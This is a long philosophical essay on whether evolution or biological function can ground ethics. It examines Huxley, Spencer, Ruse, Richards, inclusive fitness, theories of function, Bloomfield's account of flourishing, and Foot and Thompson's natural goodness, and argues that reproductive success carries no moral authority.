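Huxley also thought that morality opposes the process that produced human beings. Self-assertion brings success in the struggle for existence, whereas moral conduct requires self-restraint and is aimed at fitting as many people as possible to survive. He held that societies make moral progress by combating the struggle, and he was hopeful that they could, because people who had turned a relative of the wolf into a sheepdog ought to be able to do something about their own savage instincts.

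According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Herbert Spencer*, Huxley was criticizing Spencer when he attacked the "gladiatorial theory of existence". The criticism fits *Social Statics* better than *The Data of Ethics*, where Spencer recommends much the same peaceful and helpful conduct as Huxley. But Spencer expected evolution to lead people to behave this way, while Huxley thought they would have to work against it.

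Huxley probably exaggerated the opposition between morality and nature. In *The Descent of Man* (1871), as Fieser relates, Darwin had argued that a tribe whose members were brave, loyal and ready to help one another would defeat most other tribes, so natural selection could favour these qualities. This does not make evolution a good guide, because in Darwin's example natural selection favours kindness within a tribe through the defeat of its neighbours.

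### What later defenders claim

Ruse (2009) argues in *The Biological Sciences Can Act as a Ground for Ethics* that every traditional version of evolutionary ethics relies on the idea that evolution leads to better things, so people ought to help it along. Ruse finds such progress far from obvious and rejects the argument. He thinks ethics is an adaptation, like hands and teeth, that makes people good at cooperating. It seems to have objective authority because people would stop being moral if they thought otherwise, but nothing justifies it. If he is right, reproductive success has no moral authority either, and nobody can cite evolution to show that a childless person has failed in a duty.

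In *Justification Through Biological Faith* (1986), the historian of science Robert J. Richards does try to derive an "ought" from evolution. He asks readers to grant that natural selection, acting on families and groups, gave human beings a concern for the welfare of their community. He wants to show what would follow if this history were true, and does not try to prove it.

In one argument, Richards compares morality with logic. He claims that just as people evolved to reason by certain logical rules, they evolved to reason by the rule that if an action benefits the community, they ought to do it. A person who sees a child drowning and concludes "I ought to try to save this child" has applied the rule correctly and committed no fallacy. Richards answers those who question the rule itself by saying that human beings are fundamentally moral creatures, and that whatever is fundamentally of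 a certain sort ought to act accordingly.

This reply is weak because "ought" can express an expectation. A train that left on time ought to arrive by noon, but nobody thinks it has done wrong if it is late. If human beings evolved to care about their community, we can reasonably expect that most of them will. Richards needs to show more, because a moral "ought" has to apply to the person who doesn't care.

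The philosopher Alan Gewirth objected that evolution also produced murderous impulses. Richards answered that altruism and murder have different evolutionary causes and involve different motives, so explaining one does not explain the other. He is right, but he thereby concedes that some evolved motives are immoral. He therefore needs a criterion other than evolutionary origin to identify the moral ones, and he uses their aim, which is the good of the community. A person does not meet this standard by having children, and need not even achieve good results, since Richards allows that an Inca priest who sacrificed a virgin every year for the community's sake could have been a good man.

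In *Life According to Nature*, the philosopher Catherine Wilson (2025) is sympathetic to evolutionary ethics but describes the policies that writers have based on Darwinian biology as ranging "from the disappointing to the disturbing". Earlier writers focused on hunting, aggression and male promiscuity. She accepts that these are part of human nature, but argues that cooking, sharing, following rules and making peace were just as important to the survival of the species.

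Wilson's "new naturalism" draws on evolutionary biology and on societies outside industrial civilisation, including some that Spencer would have ranked low. She cites the anthropologist James Woodburn's account of egalitarian nomads who use up or give away their goods instead of accumulating them. Such evidence can show which ways of living people are likely to find oppressive and which habits will be hard to change. Wilson denies that morality permits every behaviour that evolution has disposed people to, and she thinks the point of morality is to protect the weak from abuse by the strong. She uses evolution to understand the people who have to live under moral rules, but judges the rules by other values.

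### A donor, a parent and a nurse

None of these writers ranks lives by the number of descendants, but anyone who takes literally the claim that people exist to pass on their genes has to. Biologists have a suitable measure, inclusive fitness, which W. D. Hamilton published in 1964. Because helping a relative to reproduce also passes on shared genes, it counts an individual's own offspring plus the extra offspring that relatives have because of the individual's help, weighted by relatedness. Relatedness is the chance that two relatives share a particular gene because they inherited it from the same source. It is 0.5 for a parent and child and 0.25 for an aunt and niece.

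Consider three people. A sperm donor has 40 children and does not know that any of them exist. A second person has raised two children. A nurse has no children, but her help allowed her sister to raise two more than she otherwise would have.

| Person | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Donor | 40 × 0.5 | 20 |
| Parent | 2 × 0.5 | 1 |
| Nurse | 2 × 0.25 | 0.5 |

By this measure, the donor's life is twenty times as successful as the parent's and forty times as successful as the nurse's. Caring for patients adds nothing to the nurse's score unless they were her relatives. Her score is zero if her sister would have had the same children without her help.

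Hardly anyone would rank the three lives this way. The donor may be happy and generous, but having 40 children he has never heard of is no evidence of it. The score also leaves out nearly everything people value in being a parent. Someone who walked out on two small children, and whose relatives then brought them up well, would score the same as someone who raised two children with love.

A defender of the ranking cannot consistently dismiss these reactions as products of evolution, because the ranking's only support is the claim that evolution confers authority. A philosopher can still use fitness to help explain what flourishing is, as Bloomfield does, without measuring how good a life is by the number of descendants.

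A worse result is that the standard would justify some killings. When male lions take over a pride, they often kill cubs fathered by other males. The mothers then become fertile again sooner, and the newcomers father cubs of their own. This behaviour is probably an adaptation, and anyone who judged actions by reproductive success would have to approve of a similar killing by a human if it left the killer with more descendants. Adding a rule against harming others for the sake of reproduction would avoid this result. The rule is a good one, but it overrides reproductive success, so it needs some other justification.

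The standard also leads to false conclusions about old age. A woman of 85 with no living relatives cannot increase her reproductive success, so by this standard it makes no difference whether she spends her remaining years in pain or enjoying the company of friends. If she has a family, her life may have some value while she looks after her grandchildren, and negative value once she needs care that her children could have given the grandchildren instead. But her life matters to her, and other people owe her care and respect whether or not she has descendants or is useful to them.

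### Genes, individuals and groups

Anyone who wants to serve evolution also has to decide whose reproductive success to promote, because a gene can spread even when it badly harms animals that carry it. Some male house mice carry a stretch of DNA that they pass to about nine-tenths of their offspring instead of the usual half. This lets it spread even though males that inherit two copies are usually sterile or die before birth.

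The reproductive success of individuals and that of groups can conflict too. Imagine two groups of 100 people, one with 80 helpers and the other with 20. In the more helpful group, helpers have on average 2.5 surviving children each and everyone else has 3. In the less helpful group, the figures are 1 and 1.5. For simplicity, suppose that each child has one parent and takes after that parent. The share of helpers then falls from 80 to 77 per cent in the more helpful group and from 20 to 14 per cent in the less helpful one, because helpers have half a child fewer than others in their group. Yet across both groups, the share of helpers rises from 50 to 55 per cent, because the more helpful group grows much faster.

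A member of one of these groups who helps has fewer children, but the group as a whole has more. Both are facts about reproduction, and biology does not establish which of them people ought to care about when deciding whether to help.

Edward O. Wilson, the biologist who founded sociobiology in 1975, thought people feel this conflict. In passages that Fieser quotes, he describes them as torn between loyalty to themselves and loyalty to their family, their tribe and other "units of selection". Spencer had expected such tensions to fade as people became more altruistic, but Edward Wilson saw no resolution. Scholars disagree about how much selection between groups has contributed to human evolution. Richards's story uses it, whereas Ruse is "not very keen" on such explanations.

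### "Evolution wants us to"

People with dispositions that led to reproduction left more descendants, who inherited those dispositions. This is the literal content of the common claim that evolution "wants" people to have children. Natural selection has no wishes, so a person who remains childless has not gone against any. The claim is about people's ancestors and includes no instruction to have children.

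Animals and people do not generally pursue fitness either. They act on dispositions that raised fitness in the past. A reed warbler, for example, is disposed to put food into the open beaks in its nest. If a cuckoo has laid an egg there, the warbler keeps feeding the cuckoo chick, even after the chick has pushed all the warbler's own eggs out of the nest and grown much bigger than the warbler. The warbler is doing what warblers evolved to do, but it raises no young of its own from that nest.

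Human beings are similar in this respect. If men wanted above all to spread their genes, they would compete for the chance to donate sperm, and clinics would not need to pay them. Most people instead want sex, love, the company of children, or some mixture of these. In past environments, these desires usually led to offspring. With reliable contraception they often don't, because people can satisfy some of them while deliberately avoiding reproduction.

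The standard is therefore also ambiguous, since it could recommend either acting on the dispositions that natural selection favoured in the past or doing whatever would leave the most descendants today. The warbler acts on its evolved dispositions but doesn't maximise its descendants. A man who disliked children and sex but donated sperm as often as he could would be pursuing the most descendants while ignoring most of the dispositions that selection favoured. Neither seems to be a model for anyone else's life.

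### "A morality that dies out cannot guide anyone"

The best argument for giving reproduction some authority is that a morality can only be followed if there are people to follow it. The Shakers, a celibate Christian sect, numbered several thousand in the United States in the nineteenth century and have since dwindled to a handful. If everyone had adopted their rule, humanity would soon have died out. It seems reasonable, then, that any acceptable morality must allow enough people to have and raise children.

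This argument succeeds against a rule forbidding everyone to reproduce, at least if humanity ought to continue. It does not show that everyone has a duty to reproduce, just as the need for food does not give everyone a duty to farm. Nor does it favour having as many children as possible. People also pass on moral ideas by teaching and example, so a childless teacher may do more to keep a morality alive than a parent of many children.

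We also cannot infer that the moralities that last longest are the best. Slavery lasted for thousands of years with the approval of respected moralists. If one village perishes for sheltering refugees while a neighbouring village survives by handing them over, the neighbours' survival does not show that they acted rightly. Spencer believed that societies which respect equal freedom are happier and tend to outlast the rest. Even if he was right, a society's survival would at most be a sign that its people were living well, and its way of life would still be good because of their happiness.

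The argument also assumes that it would be bad if nobody were left to guide. Most people agree, but their reasons need not involve passing on genes. Catherine Wilson finds it "morally repellent" not to care whether a nuclear war in 2100 wipes out humanity, and she points to the years of starvation and suffering that the end of the species would involve. Someone who shares her concern has a strong reason to help prevent nuclear war, and can do so without having children.

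## Biological function and human flourishing

When a heart pumps too little blood, doctors say it is malfunctioning, meaning that it is not doing what hearts are for. This judgment seems to be a matter of biological fact, yet it includes a standard that a particular heart can fail to meet. Some philosophers hope to build an account of human life on standards of this sort. They would judge a person's character by how well it works in a human life, much as doctors judge a heart by how well it pumps blood, and would not need to consider how many children the person has.

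### What a function is

Biologists distinguish a part's function from the other things it does. Noses support glasses, for example, but that is not their function. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996), most philosophers want a theory of function to exclude such accidental uses, help explain why a part exists or behaves as it does, and account for malfunction.

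Robert Cummins proposed in 1975 that a part's function is whatever it contributes to some capacity of a larger system. The heart contributes to the body's capacity to deliver oxygen. But on this theory, a heart with a hole in it that can't circulate enough blood lacks the function of circulating blood, so it isn't failing to do anything. Cummins accepted this result. His theory also finds functions in processes that lead to disease, since a tumour's blood vessels contribute to its capacity to grow.

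Larry Wright argued in 1973 that a thing's function explains why it is there. On his analysis, the function of X is Z if X is there because it does Z and Z is a result of X's being there. Hearts are there because they pump blood, not because they make a thumping noise. Christopher Boorse objected that this analysis counts too many things as functions. A man may stay obese because his obesity keeps him from exercising, but nobody thinks that preventing exercise is the function of obesity.

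Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander avoided such cases by restricting the idea to natural selection. A trait's selected-effect function is the effect for which natural selection preserved it. The man's obesity has no such function, because natural selection didn't preserve it for any effect. Hearts do have one. Animals whose hearts pumped well left more descendants, and that is why their descendants have hearts. A diseased heart that can't pump still has the function of pumping, because it comes from a line of hearts that natural selection preserved for pumping.

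One objection is that the physician William Harvey knew what the heart was for in the early seventeenth century, long before the theory of natural selection. Millikan replied that she was explaining a theoretical term in modern biology, not what people have always meant by "function". Functions can also change over time. Feathers may have spread at first because they attracted mates, and later because they kept animals warm or helped them to fly, so some philosophers count only the effects that selection has favoured recently as functions.

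The organizational account defines function without appealing to the history of selection. Saborido, Mossio and Moreno (2011), in *Biological Organization and Cross-Generation Functions*, hold that a part has a function when it helps keep the organism going and the organism, in turn, keeps the part going. A heart circulates blood, which carries oxygen and nutrients to the body's cells, including the heart's own. This explains why a particular heart still exists, but not why there are hearts at all, which natural selection explains.

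The two theories disagree about some traits. If a mutation makes one animal's wounds heal faster, the new trait has no history of selection, but it may already have an organizational function. Natural selection preserved testes for making sperm, but sperm do nothing to keep a male alive, so the organizational theory has trouble explaining their function. Saborido and colleagues extend their account across generations to deal with reproduction. Marc Artiga and Manolo Martínez have objected that this turns it into a version of Wright's.

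### FitzPatrick's argument

William FitzPatrick accepts that living things have functions and that emotions and behaviour can have them as well as organs. He nevertheless argued in a book published in 2000 that these functions cannot be the basis of ethics, and he restates the argument in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Biology and Appeals to Natural Teleology in Ethics*. It runs roughly as follows:

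1. A trait's function depends on the effects for which natural selection preserved it.
2. Natural selection preserves a trait when it spreads the genes behind it better than rival traits spread theirs. The organism's welfare matters only if it contributes to this.
3. So an organism's functions, taken together, serve to spread its genes, and they benefit the organism only some of the time.
4. Ethics is about living well, which has little to do with spreading genes.
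5. So the standards that come with biological functions cannot be the basis of ethics.

He accepts the first premise because, without the history of selection, there seems to be no principled way to distinguish a trait's function from its useful side effects.

He gives many examples for the second premise, two of which appear in *From Biological Functions to Natural Goodness* (Moosavi 2019). In one example, male elephant seals fight violently for control of a harem, because females mate only with the dominant male. Fighting has a biological function, since males that fought left more offspring, but it often injures the seals and sometimes kills them. Micah Lott, who defends an Aristotelian view, answered that reproduction may be part of a seal's flourishing, in which case a seal can be injured while living well.

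Lott's answer does not work for FitzPatrick's other example, the conflict over sex ratio in ant colonies. In many species a sterile worker has a relatedness of 0.75 to her sisters but 0.25 to her brothers, so her genes spread better if the colony raises more females. The queen is equally related to her sons and daughters, so her genes spread best if the colony invests equally in both. In some species the workers kill male larvae. Killing them has a function in FitzPatrick's sense, but it doesn't make the workers healthier or benefit their offspring, since they have none, and it need not increase the number of young the colony produces.

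FitzPatrick allows that natural selection often favours traits that are good for the animals that have them, as working eyes and lungs usually are. But an eye's function is to see because seeing helped to spread genes, and that would be its function even if sight made animals miserable. A defender of natural standards who used only the functions that benefit people would already have to know what benefits people, and her ethics would depend on that knowledge rather than on the functions.

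### Moosavi's reply

Parisa Moosavi rejects the first premise. Physiologists, anatomists and neuroscientists often want to know what a part does for an animal now, whatever its history. She thinks they use a second concept of function, which the organizational account captures, and that applying this concept requires some idea of what it is for the organism to do well.

Moosavi bases part of her case on panic disorder, an example Justin Garson used against the organizational account. Someone who has had a panic attack may start watching for bodily sensations, mistake a harmless one for a sign of danger, and panic again. They may also avoid the place where the first attack happened and so never learn that it is safe. These habits and the disorder sustain each other, much as a heart and a body do. Yet clinicians regard the habits as part of a dysfunction. Moosavi concludes that a part has an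 organizational function only if what it does is good for the organism.

Moosavi argues that what is good for an organism is more than staying alive, because a heart with an irregular beat may keep someone alive and still malfunction. Saborido and Moreno suggested in 2015 that a malfunction narrows the range of conditions in which an organism can survive. But this requires a normal range for comparison, and Moosavi doubts that anyone can identify one from facts about causes alone. Human beings can't survive under water, for example, but nobody counts that as a malfunction.

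Moosavi's best example is Laron syndrome, an inherited condition in which the body does not respond to growth hormone. People who have it are very short and prone to obesity, but studies suggest they have a normal lifespan and a much lower risk of cancer and type 2 diabetes. Doctors still say the receptors for growth hormone are malfunctioning. She explains this by arguing that growing and developing are part of doing well as a human being, so a body that gains protection from disease by failing to grow is not maintaining itself well.

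Laron syndrome does show that doctors have a standard other than survival. But a selected-effect theorist can explain their judgment without mentioning flourishing: natural selection preserved growth hormone receptors because they respond to the hormone, and in Laron syndrome they don't. The panic example can also be interpreted differently, since Moosavi treats it as a reason to add a welfare condition to the organizational account, whereas Garson treats it as a reason to reject the account.

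Even if Moosavi is right, biology supplies only a small part of the standard for human beings. She says that human flourishing includes self-maintenance and acting for good reasons, and that people learn about good reasons through practical wisdom, not biology. She aims to show that moral judgments about people have the same form as judgments about roots and hearts, as Philippa Foot and Michael Thompson hold. On her view, even if deceit helped people survive, it would have an organizational function only if it was also compatible with living well, and biologists have no special authority on that question.

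### Bloomfield's definition of flourishing

Bloomfield expects more from biology. He claims that anything with a function has something it ought to do, and that every "ought" in human life is ultimately of this kind. On his view, a heart isn't doing what it ought to do during a heart attack, and neither is a person who believes something because he wishes it were true, a speaker who says "right" when she means "left", or a parent who neglects a child. In an earlier paper, *Tracking Eudaimonia* (2018), he called the difference between proper function and malfunction "the fundamental normative difference".

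David Enoch objects that moral facts are not natural facts because the two are "just too different". Bloomfield replies that other philosophers have respectable theories that use biological function to explain how people ought to form beliefs and use words. He argues that if those theories could be true, nobody can rule out a similar theory of how people ought to act until they have looked at its details.

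Bloomfield treats fitness as a propensity rather than a count of offspring, to avoid ranking lives by the number of descendants. He describes a custom in parts of Mexican culture in which the youngest daughter never marries and stays at home to look after her aging parents, while her older sisters marry and raise families. There is no reason to think that youngest daughters are, on average, less capable of having and raising children than their sisters, so their average fitness is the same even though they have no children. Bloomfield compares them to a thriving oak that happens to grow too far from other oaks to reproduce.

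Bloomfield distinguishes flourishing from fitness. Fitness is a propensity, whereas flourishing is something an organism actually achieves, and only some of the functions that contribute to fitness matter to flourishing. He borrows from the philosopher Tyler Burge the idea of functions that belong to the whole organism, such as eating, sleeping, finding its way, mating and caring for its young. Pumping blood is not among them, because a single organ does it. Whole-organism functions are a species' ways of dealing with what Bloomfield calls "life problems", such as obtaining food, finding shelter and getting home.

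On his definition, a living thing flourishes if and only if it has developed "to a high or excellent degree" its propensities to perform certain functions. These are the whole-organism functions that are characteristic of its species and that solve the species' life problems in normal environments, meaning the kinds of environment in which the species evolved. Normal environments for human beings include the various societies that have arisen and declined, but not a famine too severe to survive.

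The definition does not say which traits make a human life excellent. Bloomfield suggests the four cardinal virtues of Greek ethics, which he regards as excellent ways of handling problems that everybody faces:

- Courage is control over the inherited instinct to fight, flee or freeze in the face of danger.
- Temperance governs appetites and emotions. A temperate person mourns the dead, for example, but in a way that allows for recovery.
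- Justice covers all dealings with other people, including friends and family. A just person neither claims more respect than is due, which is arrogance, nor accepts less, which is servility.
- Wisdom is good judgment about what is valuable and what to do, and the other three virtues depend on it.

Bloomfield thinks that people inherit a capacity for self-control but have to become brave by practice, much as they inherit the capacity to learn a language but still have to learn English. He therefore does not regard the virtues themselves as adaptations. He also treats the link between virtue and flourishing as a hypothesis, though he expects the evidence to support it. If the evidence showed that gangsters lead the best lives human beings can hope for, he says, moral realists should take Al Capone as their model instead of Socrates.

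### Childless and sterile people

By this definition the youngest daughter can flourish, since she can become brave, temperate, just and wise without marrying. Bloomfield thinks flourishing requires having the dispositions of an excellent parent, but doesn't require having children. Caring for her parents may well develop the same patience and good judgment that her sisters need.

Suppose, however, that she longed to marry and her family forbade it. She may have the same virtues as a woman who was glad to stay at home. If so, both flourish equally under the definition, and it can't explain what the first woman has lost. Bloomfield says that advantages outside a person's control are a matter of luck and outside the scope of moral theory. But her family could have let her marry, and we can't explain how they wronged her without mentioning what she wanted.

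Sterility is a harder case for Bloomfield than childlessness, because a sterile person lacks the ability to reproduce, not just the opportunity or the wish. He notes that a sterile organism has zero fitness on every theory of fitness, but argues that it can still flourish. A sterile bee can flourish by excelling at what bees of its kind do, and a sterile person by living courageously, justly and wisely.

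This conclusion is right, and the definition allows it if conceiving a child is a function of the reproductive organs and not of the whole organism. Raising a child involves the whole person, and infertile people can be as good at it as anyone else. But natural selection gives no reason to treat conception as less important than raising a child, since without conception there is no child to raise. Bloomfield also says that mules can flourish, but his definition is hard to apply to them, because a mule is a cross between two species and has no species of its own to provide the standard.

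### Does a heart's "ought" give anyone a reason?

A heart can't act on reasons, so "this heart ought to pump" is not advice to the heart. Nor does it by itself give a doctor a reason to help the heart pump. Malaria parasites have functions too, and in Bloomfield's sense a parasite ought to multiply in its victim's blood. A drug that prevents this makes the parasite malfunction, and nobody has any reason to regret that. The heart's function explains what has gone wrong and how to put it right, but the doctor's reason to treat it is that the patient will otherwise suffer or die.

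Bloomfield can answer that people have a reason to care about their own flourishing. He holds that everyone necessarily has the purpose of living well, so nobody can dismiss advice on living well as serving someone else's goals. This is plausible if "flourishing" means living well in the ordinary sense. But Bloomfield defines it as excelling at the functions characteristic of the species, and a person can fully understand that definition and still wonder whether excelling at those functions would make her life better.

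His example of neglectful parents is persuasive because neglect is plainly wrong, but malfunction does not seem to be what makes it wrong. Cuckoos abandon every egg they lay without malfunctioning. If human fathers had evolved to desert their children, a father who left a small child to go hungry would be functioning normally, but the child would need food just as badly and the father would still be wrong to leave.

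### "Excellent" and "normal"

The phrase "a high or excellent degree" also needs explaining. Doctors can distinguish an excellent heart from an adequate one by measuring how much blood it pumps, because everyone agrees that its function is to pump blood. It is less clear what counts as success in mating or parenting. If success means having as many surviving children as possible, then excellence is just reproductive success again. If it means raising children who are happy and kind, the definition gives much better results, but only because it now includes a view about what is worth achieving.

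Bloomfield has to make this choice when he answers Elijah Millgram, who objected that natural selection has left humans with tendencies toward infanticide, rape and domination in some circumstances. Bloomfield grants that such tendencies may have helped people survive and reproduce, but he regards survival and reproduction as a minimum and says people can do better. He can't mean better at what natural selection favours, because a man who fathered many children by rape might be very good at that. He relies on moral theory, informed by evidence, to determine which inherited tendencies help people flourish. This is sensible, but it means biology has not supplied the whole standard.

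Other philosophers who appeal to human nature state the extra premise openly. Von Kriegstein (2024), in *Perfection and Success*, describes a theory that combines an account of human nature with a single normative principle to reach conclusions about what makes people better off. It is not meant to derive an "ought" from an "is". Bloomfield's theory would be similar if he added the premise that it is good for people to excel at characteristically human functions. He would then have to defend this premise but would no longer need to derive it from biology.

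Whether an environment is normal can also depend on what someone wants to know. In *Morality and Virtue*, Copp and Sobel (2004) compare several ways experts might evaluate animals. A biologist describing a species of parrot may use the birds in its historical range as her model, although parrots with the same traits might do badly in places where escaped parrots have settled. An evolutionary biologist would look at an animal's expected genetic contribution to future generations. A vet who cared only about individual animals might count alarm calls as a fault, because they endanger the caller for the sake of the group. All three might know the same facts about an animal and still disagree about whether it was a good example of its kind.

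Bloomfield's definition uses the environments in which a species evolved. But to explain why infanticide is not part of human flourishing, he points out that mothers today rarely kill their newborns when they have other options, and says their choices are as relevant as those of mothers in the distant past. He is right that desperate circumstances are a poor guide to how people should live, but the reason is that people suffer and do terrible things in them. Human beings may well have faced such circumstances throughout their evolution, in which case the circumstances are not abnormal in the sense the definition requires.

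### Copp and Sobel on unjust societies

If the virtues are what people need in order to flourish, a vicious person should generally be worse off than a virtuous one. Copp and Sobel doubt this. They imagine a slave society in which someone who goes along with slavery can expect a long life full of privilege, enjoyment, love and achievement, while anyone who speaks out can expect hostility or worse. A less virtuous person may have the better life there.

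They were criticizing Rosalind Hursthouse, who holds that the virtues are the most reliable route to flourishing. She could reply that nobody really flourishes in evil times, but Copp and Sobel think this misses the point, since one life can still be much better than another. They offer her a better reply, which compares virtue to not smoking. If a country imprisoned non-smokers as traitors, people there might live longer if they smoked, but not smoking would still generally be good for health. Virtue may likewise be good for people in general. But people can often tell when their own case is an exception, and a slaveholder who asks whether he would be better off giving up his privileges is asking about his own case.

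Hursthouse could also make virtue part of what "flourishing" means, so that, by definition, no slaveholder flourishes. Copp and Sobel respond that the claim is then true but uninteresting, and that she would have to explain why people who are not yet virtuous should want this kind of flourishing.

Bloomfield takes up the objection, using Thomas Jefferson as his example. He assumes for the sake of argument that Jefferson was as just as he knew how to be, and says that Jefferson would have had a better life in a society without slavery. But Jefferson could also have freed the people he enslaved, sold his plantation at Monticello and lived more modestly somewhere else, perhaps in Boston. Bloomfield accepts that Jefferson would have been better off doing so, despite the loss of wealth. Jefferson had written that all men are created equal, so freeing the people he enslaved would have ended his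 hypocrisy, and Bloomfield thinks hypocrisy on this scale damaged his life.

Jefferson is a convenient example because he knew that slavery was corrupting and had other ways to earn a living. A slaveholder who sincerely believed in slavery would not be a hypocrite, and someone whose only alternative was prison would have much more to lose. To cover the sincere slaveholder, Bloomfield claims more generally that it is bad for people to value what is bad, even if they mistake it for good. This may be true, but it is a moral claim about what makes a life go well, and it does not follow from the biology of whole-organism functions. Bloomfield adds that even if it is false, there are still facts about which lives go better. Copp and Sobel can agree, since their objection is that some of those facts may favour the slaveholder.

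It would also be strange if the case against slavery depended on its effects on slaveholders. Frederick Douglass, who had been enslaved, wrote that slavery harmed the owners too, and Bloomfield cites him in support. But Jefferson owed the people he enslaved their freedom whether or not freeing them would have made his own life better.

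## Natural goodness: judging people as members of their kind

An oak with shallow, weak roots has something wrong with it, because an oak needs deep, strong roots to take up water and stay upright. People can see this without knowing how oaks evolved or having any use for them. In *Natural Goodness* (2001), the British philosopher Philippa Foot argued that a moral judgment about a person has the same form. On her view, to call a man unjust is to say that his will is defective, given how human beings live and what they need. She took much of the theory from her student Michael Thompson, and Rosalind Hursthouse defended a similar one in *On Virtue Ethics* (1999).

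Lott (2018) explains in *Foot's Grammar of Goodness* that Foot originally planned to call the book *The Grammar of Goodness*, using "grammar" for the logical connections among judgments. She was not claiming that biologists can discover moral truths. FitzPatrick argues that biological functions ultimately serve to spread genes. His argument therefore threatens Foot's view only if the standard for a living thing comes from its history of selection, and she and Thompson thought it comes from somewhere else.

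### How a kind of creature lives

In the last part of *The Representation of Life* (1995), Thompson asks how people describe a kind of living thing. In one of his examples, the narrator of a nature documentary says that the female bobcat gives birth to two to four cubs in spring, while the film shows one bobcat with three. If those cubs die of distemper, the film-makers can finish with another family without deceiving anyone, because the narration is about the bobcat as a kind. Thompson calls such statements natural-historical judgments. Their general form is "The S is (or has, or does) F", where S is a kind of living thing.

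A natural-historical judgment can be true of a kind even if it is false of most members, so it isn't a statistical claim. The mayfly breeds shortly before it dies, though most mayflies die before they can breed. Natural-historical judgments can also be joined together. If cats have four legs and cats have two eyes, then cats have four legs and two eyes. Claims about most members of a group can't always be joined this way, because if six villagers out of ten own a bicycle and six own a dog, perhaps only two own both. By joining enough natural-historical judgments, a naturalist could give a true description of the bobcat that is so free of flaws that no actual bobcat has ever matched it.

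These judgments are not claims about evolution either. A student dissecting a frog who asks what the heartbeat is for wants to know what it does in the life of a frog, and the answer is that it circulates the blood. Thompson says that such judgments are "in no sense hypotheses about the past". He adds that even if God had created an animal so that there would be pink fur along a riverbank, that would not change what the fur does for the animal.

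Thompson holds that from "the S is F" and "this S is not F", we can infer "this S is defective in that it is not F". By this rule, a lioness that never teaches her cubs to hunt is defective in that respect. Foot's version is less strict. A blue tit without the blue patch on its head differs from the usual description, but it is not defective if it can still feed, mate and do everything else blue tits need to do.

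The standard for judging an organism depends on its kind. Thompson (2007), in *Apprehending Human Form*, imagines a biologist who finds a tiny jellyfish with stunted tentacles and takes it for a deformed member of a familiar species. She then finds a reef full of similar ones and realises that they belong to a new species, which she names the umbrella jelly. The first specimen was healthy, and she had judged it by the standard of the wrong species.

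### From human needs to the virtues

Foot treats practical reason, the ability to act on reasons, as a human faculty like sight. A cat that can't see a tomato ripening has nothing wrong with its eyes, but a person who can't see it does. Similarly, she thinks, what counts as reasoning well depends on the kind of creature that is reasoning. Her route from human needs to the virtues can be set out as follows:

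1. Human beings cannot live well without one another's help, and they need to be able to trust one another's promises and to be safe from attack.
2. They can have these things only if people generally treat a promise, a right or another person's distress as a reason to act.
3. So treating these things as reasons is part of reasoning well as a human being.
4. So a person who does not treat them as reasons has a defective will.

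The third step is open to question, because a cheat can enjoy the benefits of other people's honesty. Foot answers that the standard for an individual comes from the needs of its kind, even when the individual would do better by not meeting it. A wolf that eats with the pack but never joins the hunt is defective, even if it is well fed. Foot quotes Peter Geach's remark that people need virtues as bees need stings. Honeybees need stings as a kind, even though a bee that stings a person usually dies.

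Foot reached this view after changing her mind twice, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philippa Foot* (2018). In 1959 she argued that everyone has reason to be just because justice benefits the just person. By 1972 she thought that morality, like etiquette, gives reasons only to people who care about it. In her last work she discussed a farm boy from the Sudetenland who refused to join the SS, the Nazi paramilitary force, and was condemned to death. She thought his choice was rational even though he may have wanted very much to live, and that any theory of rationality that implies otherwise is mistaken.

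Hursthouse says that people judge a social animal by how well its traits serve four ends: its own survival, the continuation of its species, its freedom from pain and characteristic enjoyment, and the good functioning of its group. She applies these ends to human character, but adds that the characteristic human way of life is to do what one sees reason to do. *Transcending Our Biology* (Kirkham 2013) separates two claims in Hursthouse's theory, that the virtues benefit the people who have them and that they make those people good human beings. The farm boy is a difficulty mainly for the first claim.

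### Choosing not to have children

If human beings reproduce, Thompson's rule seems to imply that every childless adult is defective. Foot accepted that being unable to reproduce is a defect, but denied that choosing not to is, because "human good is not the same as plant or animal good". She thought the demands of a person's work, for instance, could be a reason to give up family life. The value of having children also depends on things other animals lack, such as parents' ambitions for their children. In Foot's theory, human needs help determine what counts as reasoning well, and people judge a choice by the reasons for it, so a woman who remains childless for a good reason has reasoned well.

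Bloomfield objects that Foot did not need to treat human beings as an exception. If fitness is a propensity, a childless person can be as fit as anyone else. But this shows only that the person's capacities are sound, not that she made a good choice, which is what Foot wanted to explain.

Foot's explanation raises a problem, however. Human beings need children as well as justice, so if someone may have good reason not to have children, a thief may ask why he cannot have good reason to be dishonest. The obvious answer is that stealing, unlike remaining childless, wrongs someone. That is a good answer, but it relies on a moral judgment about which reasons are good, and a description of how human beings live does not by itself supply that judgment.

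### Cruelty as part of the human way of life

A naturalist who studied human beings would find cruelty as well as justice. Elijah Millgram, reviewing Thompson's work in 2009, called it "pollyannish" to suppose that justice belongs to the human form of life. As Bloomfield reports, the anthropologist Sarah Hrdy found that mothers who can't care for a newborn often abandon it, and in the worst circumstances may kill it. The naturalist could write that when food is short, the human mother abandons her newborn. That statement is not a statistic, and it fits with other facts about human life, since abandoning the newborn may save her older children. By Thompson's rule, a mother who kept her baby through a famine would be defective.

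In a 2006 paper, Chrisoula Andreou also argued that a species can have more than one sound type. Among bluegill sunfish, for example, some males build and guard nests, while smaller ones sneak in and fertilise the eggs. The smaller males are a second sound type, not defective nest-builders. If humans are similar, a minority of ruthless people might be as sound as everyone else, even if most people need to be just.

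Defenders reply that Millgram and Andreou misunderstand where the standard comes from. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that Andreou misreads Foot as claiming that people need moral goodness to survive and reproduce. Foot denied this, and thought that justice may require someone to forgo having children or even to die. According to the encyclopedia, Micah Lott thinks her view preserves the autonomy of ethics, meaning that ethics does not reduce to any other subject. On his reading, moral virtue involves knowing the human form of life, but people gain this knowledge by reasoning well about what to do. A record of what people have done in famines can't show that abandoning a child is good human reasoning.

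Thompson supports this reply by arguing that people know some things about their own kind without observing it. A man who gets up to put a camera away upstairs knows what he is doing before anyone watching could tell. A woman in pain knows it without examining herself, and she can infer that human beings can feel pain. A Martian would have to learn this by watching people. Thompson thinks that people may likewise know without observation that justice is part of good human reasoning.

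He claims only to have made room for this possibility, and his examples give it little further support. The woman's pain shows that human beings can feel pain. A person moved by justice likewise shows that human beings can be moved by justice, but a bully who enjoys frightening people shows that they can also enjoy cruelty. Neither example establishes which disposition is the defect, because both show only what human beings are capable of.

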